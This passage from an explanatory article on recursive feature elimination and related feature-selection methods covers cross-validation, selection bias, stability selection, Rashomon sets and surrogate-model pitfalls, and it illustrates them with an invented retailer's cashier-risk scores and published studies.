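Scikit-learn's rankings can add to the confusion. If an analyst asks for five features, all five get rank 1, which means only that they were selected. The other features are ranked from 2 upwards, with higher numbers for those eliminated earlier.

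RFE is most useful to a retailer who wants to stop collecting some columns of data, because it estimates how well a model can perform without them. It doesn't directly show what would happen if a cashier changed their behaviour. It also doesn't describe the original 28-feature model, because the final model's coefficients come from refitting on only the remaining features.

### Choosing how many features to keep

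The algorithm produces a subset of every size but doesn't say which size to use. The usual way to decide is cross-validation. The software tool described in scikit-learn's *RFECV* runs RFE separately on each split of the records. With five-fold cross-validation, this works as follows:

1. Divide the records into five parts.
2. Run the whole elimination on four parts, and measure the accuracy of each subset size on the fifth.
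3. Repeat this until each part has served once as the test.
4. Average the five accuracy figures for each size, and choose the size with the highest average.
5. Run RFE on all the records until that many features remain.

The five runs can keep different features, even when lists of the same length are similarly accurate across runs. Cross-validation therefore determines the length of the list but provides no evidence that each feature on it belongs there.

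The accuracy curve is often nearly flat around its peak. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) uses RFE to shorten a questionnaire. Five-fold cross-validation selected 27 questions, but accuracy was already above 98% with just over 20. If a few questions make so little difference, it may be worth removing them to spare respondents the effort. A common rule is to take the smallest subset whose average accuracy is within one standard error of the best.

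Sometimes the length of the list depends on how it will be used. *DOT* (2026) presents a system that tunes database settings and uses RFE to narrow down which ones to adjust. It always keeps at least ten, even if cross-validation selects fewer, so that the later search has enough variety. For a manager, the limit is more likely to be attention. If cross-validation selects 15 features and the manager can read only five, the cross-validation curve shows how much accuracy is lost with the shorter list.

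Guyon and Elisseeff describe another option, adding fake features that contain random numbers. One group of researchers added three and discarded every real feature that was less relevant than one of the fakes. A retailer could do the same with its 28 columns. This tests whether a feature does better than noise, but it may still leave too many features for a manager.

### Dropping several features at once

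Dropping one feature at a time takes one fit per feature. This is trivial for 28 features, but the leukaemia data requires 7,129 fits. Guyon and colleagues needed about three hours to rank all the leukaemia genes on a Pentium computer, and 15 minutes to rank the 2,000 colon genes.

In one set of experiments, the first step cut the 7,129 genes to 4,096, and each later step halved the number. This schedule can reach a single gene with only 14 fits. scikit-learn lets the analyst choose how many features to drop at each step, as a number or a percentage.

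Dropping several features at a time brings back the weakness of ranking only once. In the five-copy example, the three copies of x2 have the smallest weights in the first fit, so dropping three features at once would remove all of them and leave two copies of x1. Guyon and colleagues got better results by dropping one gene at a time, but the difference was significant only for subsets of fewer than 100 genes. They suggest starting with large steps and switching to single features once a few hundred remain. With 28 columns, there is no reason to drop more than one at a time.

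Ordinary RFE treats every column as a separate feature, even when several columns represent one feature. *Network-Level Travel Time Prediction Considering The Effects of Weather and Seasonality* (2026) applies RFE with linear regression to 93 candidate columns, 43 of which are yes/no columns made from dates and times. Ordinary RFE could keep the column for Tuesday and drop the one for Wednesday. An analyst who wants to know whether the day of the week matters should combine the contributions of all seven columns, as Rousseeuw does, and keep or drop them together.

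### Random forests and other curved models

RFE works with any model that gives each feature a measure of importance. DOT and the life satisfaction study both use a random forest. A standard measure of importance in a forest is how much the splits on a feature reduce the error, added up over all the decision trees.

The argument for squared weights doesn't apply to a forest, which has no weights to square, but refitting can still help. If two features are nearly identical, some trees split on one and some on the other, so the importance is divided between them until RFE drops one and refits the forest. The DOT paper argues for RFE with cross-validation over ranking the settings once, because a single ranking needs an arbitrary cutoff.

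A forest can also use features that matter only in combination. But its importance scores have no sign, so a manager would learn that voids matter but not whether many voids raise or lower the score.

Guyon and colleagues extended their method to support vector machines with curved boundaries. Such a model compares a new record with the training records, each of which has a weight. To test a feature, the method keeps these weights fixed, leaves the feature out of the comparisons and calculates how much the training objective changes. It then drops the feature with the smallest change and retrains the model.

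One test used a checkerboard pattern in which two features were informative only in combination, like the two coins in the earlier example, and another 50 were noise. The method found the right two features in 22 of 30 trials with 30 training records, and in 28 of 30 with 40 records. A linear model would be no use here, because the best linear fit to the true pattern puts no weight on either feature.

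The most accurate model in Yang and Borowczak's cashier study was also a support vector machine with a curved function, though it predicted a number instead of a group. Guyon and colleagues say the method extends to such models. A retailer could therefore run RFE on its best model instead of a linear one, but Guyon and colleagues' checkerboard results are only preliminary evidence that this works well.

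### Stepwise regression, lasso and exhaustive search

RFE is a form of *backward elimination*, which statisticians also use in stepwise regression. Backward stepwise regression typically drops the feature with the smallest t-statistic and stops when all the remaining features pass a significance test. Forward stepwise regression starts with no features and adds the one that improves the fit most at each step. Some versions combine the two, so a feature can be removed and later added back.

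Lasso selects features through its penalty. Guyon and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind with support vector machines, but it didn't perform as well as RFE on their data. They also point out that the analyst controls the number of features only indirectly, by setting the strength of the penalty. Someone who needs exactly five features has to try different penalties until five remain.

*Exhaustive search* tries every subset of the desired size and keeps the best one. The till example shows how the methods differ if there is enough data to estimate the coefficients precisely.

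| Method | Best single feature | R² | Best pair | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFE | x1 or x2 | 0.50 | x1 and x2 | 1.00 |
| Forward stepwise | x3 | 0.80 | x3 and either x1 or x2 | 0.83 |
| Lasso, then refitting | x3 | 0.80 | never selects exactly two | – |
| Exhaustive search | x3 | 0.80 | x1 and x2 | 1.00 |

Forward selection makes the opposite mistake to RFE. It starts with the best single feature, the hurried count (x3), and cannot drop it later, so it misses the best pair. No method that produces nested subsets could find both, because the best pair doesn't contain the best single feature. With a strong penalty, lasso also selects only x3. As the penalty weakens, x1 and x2 enter together, and x3 stays in the model until the penalty reaches zero.

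Exhaustive search is practical with 28 features, which form only 28 × 27 / 2 = 378 pairs. It is too slow for thousands of genes. The 7,129 leukaemia genes, for example, form about 25 million pairs. The next table gives the number of fits each method needs to choose two features out of 28.

| Method | Fits |
|---|---|
| Ranking the coefficients once | 1 |
| RFE, or backward stepwise with t-statistics | 26 |
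| Forward stepwise, trying each candidate | 55 |
| Exhaustive search | 378 |
| Backward elimination, refitting without each candidate in turn | 403 |

Cross-validated RFE with five folds needs 140 fits to measure the accuracy of every subset size from 28 features down to 1, then up to 28 more on the full data. Exhaustive search needs many more fits as the subset gets larger, from 378 for two features to 3,276 for three and 98,280 for five. A least-squares fit to data on 900 cashiers takes a tiny fraction of a second, so even a search for the best five features is feasible. Some algorithms can also find the best least-squares subset of every size from 30 or 40 features without fitting most of the combinations.

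A more serious objection is that the best subset on the training records may be best only by chance. Guyon and colleagues searched combinations of the leukaemia genes that RFE had selected and easily found a pair that gave no errors in cross-validation on the 38 training patients but 13 errors on 34 other patients. They concluded that RFE resists this kind of overfitting better, though they did not yet understand why. One likely reason is that a greedy method tries far fewer combinations, so it has fewer chances to find one that does well by luck.

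*Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) uses simulations to compare how accurately several methods predict new data, but it doesn't include RFE. Exhaustive search and forward stepwise performed similarly throughout, which suggests that cases like the till example are not typical. Lasso often beat exhaustive search unless the signal was strong compared with the noise. The *relaxed lasso*, which partly undoes lasso's shrinkage of the selected features' coefficients, did about as well as the best method in every setting. The linear cashier models left more than half of the variance unexplained, so lasso might well predict better there.

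For choosing two features from 28 columns, however, RFE is hard to justify. With almost 900 cashiers in the training set and only 378 possible pairs to search, a pair is much less likely to win by luck than in a study with 38 patients and thousands of genes. Exhaustive search also gives the analyst the accuracy of every pair, while RFE returns only one pair. If the best pair has an R² of 0.30 and a dozen others have 0.29, the analyst should tell the manager that the choice between them is almost arbitrary.

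## How accurate and how repeatable the selected subset is

Guyon and colleagues reported that two of the 7,129 genes were enough to tell the two types of leukaemia apart without error. They tested this with *leave-one-out* testing, which trains the model on all patients but one, predicts the one left out, and repeats this for every patient. But they had already chosen the two genes by running RFE on all 72 patients, so each patient's data had influenced the choice of genes later used to classify that patient. Statisticians call the resulting overstatement of accuracy *selection bias*.

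In a fairer test in the same paper, Guyon and colleagues selected genes using 38 patients and tested them on the other 34. Two genes classified 88% of the test patients correctly, and sets of 8 and 16 genes made no errors. That is impressive, but zero errors in 34 patients is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%, and 8 and 16 were the best of 14 set sizes on those same patients.

### Redoing the selection for every test

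Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured the size of the bias. They randomly split the 62 colon samples into a training half and a test half, each with 20 tumours and 11 normal tissues. They ran RFE on the training half only, tested each subset of genes on the other half, and averaged the results over 50 splits. For leukaemia they did the same with 38 training and 34 test patients.

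Guyon and colleagues had reported 98% accuracy on the colon data with four genes. In the new test, the lowest error for any subset size was 17.5%, with 26 genes. Calling every sample a tumour would give an error of 35%, so the genes were informative, but much less than the 98% figure would indicate. For leukaemia, which is easier to classify, the corrected error was about 5%.

Part of the gap arises because training on half the samples makes a model somewhat worse. With all the samples, Ambroise and McLachlan still estimated the bias at 10 to 15 percentage points for the colon data and 2 to 3 for leukaemia. Six of the colon samples may be mislabelled. Removing them almost eliminated the bias, but Ambroise and McLachlan point out that any method looks good without the difficult cases.

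They also shuffled the labels of the colon samples, so that no gene could have a real connection with them, and ran RFE on 20 such datasets. Leave-one-out testing on the selected genes gave an error close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with only eight. When they redid the selection for each test, the estimated error was between 40% and 45%, as it should be for meaningless labels.

Selecting genes hardly improved accuracy in either dataset. The corrected error stayed about the same as RFE removed genes, until about 64 were left, and then rose sharply. Using fewer genes could still make a test cheaper, and a retailer might similarly be able to drop many columns with little loss of accuracy. The results are less encouraging for someone who wants to keep only two columns.

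Selection bias should be much smaller for the cashiers, because there are fewer features to choose from and more records. If all 28 features were noise and an analyst picked the two most correlated with the risk factor, their R² on those same records would average about 0.01 with 890 records and roughly 0.15 with 62. Yang and Borowczak don't report the accuracy of any model with only two features, so a manager can't tell how much accuracy the short lists lose compared with all 28 features.

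### Nested cross-validation

The correct procedure treats feature selection as part of training:

1. Divide the records into ten parts and set one aside.
2. Using only the other nine parts, standardise the features, run RFE, choose the number of features and any penalty, and fit the final model.
3. Test that model once on the part set aside.
4. Repeat until each part has been the test, and average the results.
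5. Run step 2 on all the records to get the list for the manager.

Choosing the number of features in step 2 requires a second cross-validation inside the nine parts, so the procedure is called *nested*. The best score from ordinary cross-validated RFE is slightly too high because it comes from the same test parts used to choose the number of features. Barnard (2026), in *RobustModelMaker*, used five outer parts, five inner parts and 20 combinations of settings, or 500 fits, not counting the elimination itself. The nested procedure is still quick with 28 columns.

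The average from step 4 applies to the procedure, not to any one list. Ambroise and McLachlan note that with thousands of genes, the list from each round may share only a few genes with the final list.

Fixing the number of features beforehand removes one of the inner choices. *Modeling Factors Associated with Smoking Dependence Severity Using Binary Classification-Based Machine Learning* fixed the number at 13, used RFE to get there from 49 variables, and repeated the selection in each of ten training sets. A retailer who has already decided that managers can read five features could do the same.

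### P-values after selection

Ordinary regression software calculates p-values and confidence intervals as if the analyst had chosen the features before seeing the data, even if the analyst used the data to select them. If 28 independent features are all unrelated to the target, each has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. The selected features' coefficients also tend to be too large, because a feature is more likely to be selected when chance has exaggerated its effect.

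There are several remedies:

- Select the features on one half of the records and calculate the p-values on the other half. This is simple and valid, but the intervals are about 40% wider than with all the records, and another random split might select other features.
- Make the intervals wide enough for every model the search could have chosen. The 378 possible pairs of cashier features have 756 coefficients between them. A simple correction for that many gives intervals of about four standard errors either side instead of two.
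- Use *selective inference*, which compares the result only with datasets that would have led to the same selection. The calculations exist for lasso and stepwise regression, among other methods, but the intervals can be extremely wide.
- Repeat the selection on many resampled datasets and look at how much the coefficients vary.

*Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026) takes the last approach for models of survival times. It uses the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws random samples of the same size as the data, with replacement, so some records appear several times in a sample and others not at all. It repeats the selection in each sample and gives any feature that isn't selected a coefficient of zero. An analyst can then see, for example, that a coefficient is usually around 0.4 but is zero in a third of the samples. This is more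 informative than a single interval, though the range of bootstrap values doesn't always have the coverage of a true 95% confidence interval.

The easiest solution for a manager's list is to leave out the p-values. If someone needs them, splitting the records is probably the best option with 900 cashiers.

### Measuring how much two lists agree

Even an accurate list may not be repeatable. Guyon and colleagues noticed that a slight change in the set of features often led RFE to rank them in a completely different order.

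The *Jaccard index* measures the overlap of two lists as the number of features they share divided by the number of different features on either list. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Long lists overlap a lot by chance, however. The *Kuncheva index* corrects for this when both lists have the same length. For two lists of k features, chosen from n and sharing r, it is

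(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

The term k²/n is the number of features that two random lists would share on average. A Kuncheva index of 1 means the lists are identical, and a value near 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance, according to *Impact of Radiomics Parameters and Clinical Integration on Prognostication*, which uses both indices to compare lists of features from medical images.

For the three pairs of cashier features, k is 2 and n is 28, so k²/n is 0.143. Least squares and ridge share one feature, which gives

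(1 − 0.143) / (2 − 0.143) = 0.46

Lasso's pair shares no feature with either of the other two, so both comparisons score −0.143 / 1.857 = −0.08, the lowest value possible here. The average over the three comparisons is 0.10. If three pairs were drawn at random from the 28 columns, at least two of them would share a feature 37% of the time, so this much agreement is weak evidence that the selection is repeatable.

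These figures compare three methods on one dataset. An analyst has to rerun a method on different samples of cashiers to find out whether it would pick the same features again. The index also treats "department sales total amount" and "department sales item count" as no more alike than any other two columns, although they may be nearly interchangeable.

### How repeatable is RFE?

Sunny (2025), in *TangledFeatures*, tested RFE on a small molecule, using the distances between its atoms to predict two angles that describe its shape. Many of the distances are strongly correlated. For one of the angles, random forests and support vector machines using the features RFE selected reached an R² of 0.97 or more. But across ten bootstrap samples, RFE often kept different distances from the same correlated group, so its selections were poorly reproducible. Elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge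 penalties, had the same problem. Sunny's own method, which keeps one feature from each group, was more reproducible but slightly less accurate.

Barnard tested RFE with random forests and cross-validation on three scientific datasets. Each list of selected features came from four fifths of the training records, so any two lists shared three quarters of their records. On sensor data from semiconductor production, RFE kept an average of 254 of 590 features, and the Jaccard index between lists averaged 0.27. If every list had 254 features, random selection would also give an average of 0.27. RFE still had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared, though the differences were small.

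Other results are less clear-cut. *SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 selection methods on 71 real datasets, using 25 bootstrap samples for each stability test. Backward elimination was only slightly more stable than picking features at random. But up to 47% of its runs exceeded the one-hour time limit, after which the software chose the remaining features at random, so this result is little guide to how stable RFE would be with 28 columns. In *Machine Learning Framework for Ovarian Cancer Diagnostics Using Plasma Lipidomics and Metabolomics*, RFE was the most stable method for comparing two groups, while lasso was extremely unstable. According to the study, this was partly because RFE selected long lists of markers, one of which had 85.

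Penalised linear models can be unstable too. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) selected 100 diagnosis codes for predicting opioid use disorder. Elastic net's lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.69 across bootstrap samples, compared with 0.77 to 0.98 for three other methods, probably because many diagnoses are correlated.

Schäfer and colleagues found that most methods become more stable as the number of records per feature rises. The cashier study had about 32 training records per feature, many more than a typical gene study. Its lists may therefore be fairly repeatable, apart from swaps between similar columns, but nobody has published a test of this.

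The most balanced method in SelectArena was the F-test, which for a numerical target ranks features by the size of their individual correlations with it. It was among the most stable methods and among the best at rejecting the pure-noise features that Schäfer and colleagues had added. They recommend it when people need to interpret the list. It is a sensible choice for showing which features are informative by themselves, but it can fill a short list with copies of one feature.

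### Stability selection

If one run of RFE is unreliable, an analyst can run it many times and count. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed this in 2010 under the name *stability selection*:

1. Draw a random half of the records.
2. Run the selection method on it and note which features it keeps.
3. Repeat this, say, 100 times.
4. Keep the features selected in at least a certain share of the runs, such as 70%.

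The method works with lasso, RFE and almost any other feature selector. *The influence of feature selection methods on accuracy, stability and interpretability* (2011) applied it to RFE by counting how often each gene ranked near the top across 50 bootstrap samples. It also averaged the ranks, which avoids a sharp cutoff.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved a limit on the expected number of irrelevant features that reach the threshold. If each run selects q of n features and the threshold is t, the limit is q² / ((2t − 1)n). For runs that select 2 of 28 features and a threshold of 70%, it is 4 / (0.4 × 28), or about 0.36. The proof assumes that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful when some of them are correlated with relevant ones.

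Barnard's software combines stability selection with nested cross-validation. The next table compares it with RFE on the three datasets. The columns for random lists give the Jaccard index expected by chance for lists of the average length.

| Dataset | Features | Kept by RFE | Jaccard index | Random lists | Kept by stability selection | Jaccard index | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
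| Semiconductor production | 590 | 254 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 308 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Urban land cover | 147 | 85 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 56 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Graphene oxide | 309 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 138 | 0.90 | 0.29 |

On the first two datasets, stability selection was much more repeatable than RFE and about as accurate. On the third, its typical error was over three times as large as that of RFE, which needed only three features because the target depended mostly on the material's chemical composition. RFE's lists were also far more repeatable there than chance would explain. So RFE can do well when a few features dominate. A manager who can read only five features also can't use a list of 138, even if the list is stable.

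### When similar features split the vote

Stability selection has a weakness that matters for the cashier data. Suppose a retailer draws 100 random halves of its records and uses RFE to pick two features from each half. Suppose also that item count and sales value have a correlation of 0.95, and every run picks exactly one of them. Voids and refunds are uncorrelated with everything else. The first column of numbers shows how often each feature might be selected.

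| Feature | Runs that select it | Stability allowing for correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Item count | 52% | 0.95 |
| Sales value | 48% | 0.95 |
| Voids | 75% | 0.75 |
| Refunds | 25% | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 70%, only voids stay on the list. Sales volume was important in every run, but its votes were split between two columns, so neither reached 70%.

One solution is to group similar features in advance and count a vote for any member as a vote for the group. Sales volume then gets 100%, but someone has to define the groups.

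Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, propose a method that doesn't need groups. They start with an example from breast cancer research involving two pairs of genes. The pairs share no genes, but each gene in one pair is closely correlated with a gene in the other (0.974 and 0.994). A linear model can make almost the same predictions from either pair, although counting shared genes would give a similarity of zero.

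They therefore compare the *subspaces* of the two lists. A list's subspace consists of all the predictions that a linear model could make from its features. If each list has one feature, the similarity of the subspaces is the squared correlation between the two features. For one feature and a longer list, it is the R² from predicting that feature with the features on the list. A feature's stability is the average of this similarity over all the runs. Item count scores 1 in the 52 runs that select it and 0.95², or about 0.90, in the 48 that select sales value instead, for an average of 0.95.

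Both sales features now pass the threshold, but a list with both would waste a place. The subspace method of Zhang and colleagues returns several lists, here one with item count and voids and another with sales value and voids. In one of their simulations, with a threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection kept no features and had a mean squared error of 17.38 on test data. Grouping the features in advance gave a list of eight and an error of 9.20, while the subspace method gave 12 features and an error of 0.32. The difference was smaller on real breast cancer data, where the subspace method's accuracy was comparable to or better than that of the other methods.

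This could also change the conclusion about the three cashier pairs. If number of sales per day, which lasso selected, had a correlation of 0.95 with department sales item count, and the other features were uncorrelated, lasso's pair would be almost as similar to each of the other two pairs as if it shared a feature with each. Yang and Borowczak don't publish the correlations, so the Kuncheva index of −0.08 may overstate how much the pairs disagree.

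### Many good models, different features

Resampling shows what happens when the records change, but even with the same records, several models can be about equally accurate while relying on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) defines the *Rashomon set* as all the nearly optimal models of a given type.

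For a linear model with two features, one can calculate the whole set of good models. In the earlier sample A, item count and sales value had coefficients of 0.45 and 0.05, and R² was 0.25. Among all linear models with an R² of at least 0.24 on those records, the coefficient of item count ranges from 0.13 to 0.77 and that of sales value from −0.27 to 0.37, but their sum stays between 0.40 and 0.60. Good models of this kind therefore give weight to sales volume, but they differ in which of the two columns they rely on.

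*Model class reliance*, which Fisher and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies this idea to other kinds of model. It gives the smallest and largest permutation importance (loss of accuracy after shuffling the feature's values) that a feature has across the Rashomon set. If the smallest is well above zero, every good model of that type relies on the feature. If the smallest is zero and the largest is high, some good models rely heavily on the feature and others don't use it.

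*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) tested how misleading a single best model can be. For each dataset, it found at least 10,000 nearly optimal decision trees and ranked the features by how much worse the trees became without each one. It then ranked the features using the best tree alone and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. On the bank dataset, tau was −0.22 and the Jaccard index of the top five features was 0.4. With the best 100 trees instead of one, tau rose to 0.64 and the top five matched those from the full set. On a diabetes dataset, the best tree alone gave the same top five as the full set and a tau of 0.71. Relying on one model is therefore sometimes harmless, but an analyst has to check other models to know whether it is.

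Canul-Reich, Hall and colleagues found something similar with the colon samples in *Iterative feature perturbation method as a gene selector for microarray data*. RFE and their own method both reached about 82% accuracy with 70 to 200 genes, but had only 60% of those genes in common.

### What to show instead of a bare pair

After searching all 378 pairs, an analyst can keep every pair whose cross-validated R² is within, say, 0.01 of the best. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) does this on a larger scale for linear models with few features, and counts how often each feature appears among the good models. A feature in nearly all of them is hard to replace, while one in only some of them may have a correlated substitute. The analyst could show a manager the best pair with a note such as "11 other pairs predict about as well, and 9 of them include voids".

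Selection frequencies across resamples are also easy to report. In *A systems microbiology framework for reproducible multi-dataset omics integration*, a study of long COVID, two of the seven candidate markers appeared in all 50 runs, a third in 80%, and the other four in 42% or fewer. Readers can see from these frequencies that the list should probably stop after three markers. In the smoking study, five variables appeared in all ten lists and a sixth appeared in nine. Those counts somewhat overstate how stable the selection is, because any two of the ten training sets shared eight ninths of their records.

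For the invented retailer, a useful list would have two lines: sales volume, measured by item count or sales value (100% of runs), and voids (75%). Refunds, at 25%, could go in a footnote. Because the two sales columns are grouped, the retailer probably needs to collect only one of them. The analyst should report the held-out accuracy of both the short list and the full model, so that the manager can see how much the other 26 columns contribute.

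A high selection frequency doesn't prove that a feature affects the outcome or is even related to it, because a suppressor variable can be selected in every run.

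## When the explained model is not the model that makes the prediction

A short list can be accurate and repeatable but describe a model other than the *deciding model*, which produces the score the manager receives. Analysts sometimes take the list from a *surrogate*, another model that is easier to explain.

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an explanation's *faithfulness* (how accurately it describes the model's workings) from its *plausibility* (how convincing it seems to the user). A list with voids at the top would probably seem plausible to most people in loss prevention, whichever model calculated the scores.

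An analyst can end up describing the wrong thing in four ways:

- explaining a linear model while a more accurate nonlinear model produces the scores
- refitting a model on two features and describing it as if it were the model with 28
- using RFE, which shows what a new model can do without, to show what the existing model uses
- treating the target as the thing the retailer cares about, when it is really someone's formula or judgement

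### A linear list for a nonlinear model

A retailer could easily make this mistake with the results of the cashier study. The most accurate model, support vector regression with a radial kernel, has weights for training records but no coefficients for features. Yang and Borowczak also ran RFE with support vector regression, but presumably with the linear kernel, because scikit-learn's RFE requires a coefficient or an importance score for each feature. If the retailer scored its cashiers with the radial-kernel model and gave managers the lasso list, it would be explaining a model that did not produce the scores.

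Such a list can name the wrong features altogether. Suppose the deciding model looks only at shift length and gives more points to cashiers whose shifts are unusually short or unusually long:

score = x²

Here x is the shift length in standard deviations from the average and is normally distributed. The best straight line through these scores is flat, because short and long shifts raise the score equally. Suppose the records also contain the number of schedule changes, which equals x² plus noise with a variance of 2. A linear surrogate gives shift length a coefficient of 0 and schedule changes a coefficient of 0.5. The surrogate accounts for half the variance of the scores, using only a feature that the deciding model ignores.

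Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found this effect with real features. They used health survey records of 14,407 Americans to calculate an artificial risk of death from two of the 79 features, age and body mass index. Across 11 versions of the data, they gradually changed the effect of body mass index from a straight line to a U shape, with higher risk for both very thin and very heavy people. They trained a lasso logistic regression and a model made of many small decision trees on each version.

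As the effect became more curved, the linear model gave more weight to the features that were not used to calculate the risk. Some of these were related to age and body mass index in nonlinear ways, so they could partly make up for the curve that the linear model missed, and they slightly improved its accuracy on test data. The tree model relied on age and body mass index throughout.

Vowels (2020), in *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science*, adapted the experiment to warn psychologists about *misspecification*, which means fitting a model whose form doesn't match the real relationship. The log-odds of the outcome were

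1.265x₂ + (1 − q)(0.388x₁ − 0.325) + q(1.714x₁² − 1) + 0.0233

with q rising from 0 (a straight line) to 1 (a U shape). Vowels added one irrelevant variable. Its coefficient in a logistic regression grew as q rose, while its importance in a tree model stayed near zero. When q was close to 0, the logistic regression was the more accurate of the two.

Vowels describes the added variable as statistically independent of the outcome. But a variable that is unrelated to the outcome and to all the other features gets a coefficient close to zero in a large sample, however curved the true relationship is. The growing weight therefore probably came from chance or from a relationship with the other two features, as in the study by Lundberg and colleagues. Vowels concludes that misspecification can make the size and order of coefficients arbitrary, which is more than this experiment shows. The suspect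 columns are those related to a feature with a curved effect.

### An interaction that leaves both coefficients at zero

Linear models also miss *interactions*, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose a deciding model treats many refunds as suspicious at an ordinary till but normal at the returns desk, where it is suspicious to have only a few. It gives these scores:

| | Few refunds | Many refunds |
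|---|---|---|
| Ordinary till | 8 | 12 |
| Returns desk | 12 | 8 |

If the four groups are equally large, the average score is 10 for cashiers with few refunds, for cashiers with many, and for each of the two workplaces. A linear surrogate therefore gives both features a coefficient of zero and predicts 10 for everyone. The list would be empty, even though the two features completely determine the score.

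Selbæk and Hammer (2026) prove in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that the same happens with the product of any two independent features that average zero. Neither feature has an effect by itself on average, so an explanation that adds up one average-effect curve per feature can't include their interaction.

Real groups are rarely the same size. If 80% of cashiers work at ordinary tills and the rest at the returns desk, and the same share of cashiers has many refunds in both places, the average score is 8.8 with few refunds and 11.2 with many. The linear surrogate now gives many refunds a coefficient of +2.4. The true effect is +4 at an ordinary till and −4 at the returns desk, so a returns-desk cashier would get a reason with the wrong sign.

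### Refitting a model or probing a fixed one

A refitted small model can be just as misleading when the deciding model is linear. Suppose the retailer uses the earlier three-feature formula but shows managers a model refitted on voids and refunds alone. If the features are uncorrelated, the coefficients for voids and refunds don't change. The night cashier with average voids and refunds still has an official score of 12.7, above the review threshold of 12, but the two-feature model predicts 11.62. The manager would get an explanation of an average score for a cashier the retailer has picked for review.

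When features are correlated, removing some also changes the coefficients of the rest. In the till-loss example, the coefficient for voids was 0.78 in the model that included customers served, and would be 0.50 in a model without that feature. A better short list would show the largest contributions from the full model, plus one line for the total of all the others. For the night cashier, that line would be +1.08, so the manager could at least see that the main reason isn't on the list.

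The existing model can rely heavily on a feature even when a model refitted without it, as in RFE, predicts almost as well. In an earlier example with a standardised target, item count and sales value had a correlation of 0.95 and standardised coefficients of 0.25 each, while voids had a coefficient of 0.20 and no correlation with either. The next table compares three tests.

| Test | Item count | Voids |
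|---|---|---|
| Delete the column and refit: fall in R² | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Shuffle the column and keep the model: fall in R² | 0.125 | 0.080 |
| Raise one cashier's value by one standard deviation: change in predicted score | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A refitted model can easily replace one sales column with the other, but the existing model uses both, and each influences its predictions more than voids do.

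The refitting test therefore doesn't measure how much an incorrectly entered item count changes a cashier's score. If the count is off by two standard deviations, the predicted score is off by half a standard deviation of the target, no matter how well a model refitted without the column would predict. A retailer that drops the column because of this test also has to retrain the model. If it kept the old model and filled in the average for everyone, R² would fall by about 0.06, ten times the loss after refitting.

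### A target that is someone else's formula

Even a perfect explanation of the model that makes the prediction describes only how that model reproduces its target. If the consulting firm that produced the cashiers' risk factors gave voids a lot of weight, but dishonest cashiers mostly stole through refunds, an accurate model would still rank voids first. Managers would learn nothing from that ranking about how cashiers steal, even if the model's R² were close to 1.

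A retailer with such a target may not need a model to find out what matters, since it could ask the firm for its weights. The study's results suggest the answer would be complicated. If the risk factor were a fixed weighted sum of the 28 columns, least squares would have recovered it almost exactly from about 890 records, but its held-out R² was only 0.22. The firm must have used thresholds or other nonlinear rules, information outside the 28 columns, weights that varied between cashiers, or the analysts' own judgement, and a list of linear coefficients can't show which.

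Targets that look more objective can have the same problem. A model trained to predict whether someone will be arrested also learns where the police make arrests. A retailer could train a model on confirmed thefts, but if it investigates only cashiers with high risk factors, most of the confirmed cases will come from that group. The new model would reflect some of the consultants' choices. Also investigating a random sample of cashiers would help, though theft may be too rare for a small sample to contain many cases.

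### Removing a sensitive feature

Removing a sensitive feature such as sex from the list doesn't change the scores. Even removing it from the model may not eliminate its influence, because correlated features can carry the same information.

Suppose that half the cashiers are women, that 80% of the women and 20% of the men work at the customer-service desk, and that past risk scores were 2 points higher for women for no good reason. The retailer deletes the column for sex and refits a linear model. If nothing else is related to sex, working at the desk gets a coefficient of 1.2. Women now score 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.72 points more than men on average, which is 36% of the original gap. Men at the desk also get the 1.2 points.

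That 36% is the R² from predicting sex with the desk column. In least squares, the share of such a gap that remains after a feature is removed always equals the R² from predicting that feature with the features still in the model. A retailer can therefore test the remaining columns by trying to predict sex from them. With job, hours and store all available, the R² could be much higher, and if the model that makes the decisions is nonlinear, it might recover even more of the gap.

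The opposite mistake is also possible. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this linear model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias.

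Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. In that case, race could have gained weight in the surrogate the same way schedule changes did in the shift-length example. COMPAS could still disadvantage a group through correlated features alone. A surrogate may therefore include a sensitive feature that the deciding model doesn't use, or omit one that still influences the scores.

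### Four checks on the deciding model

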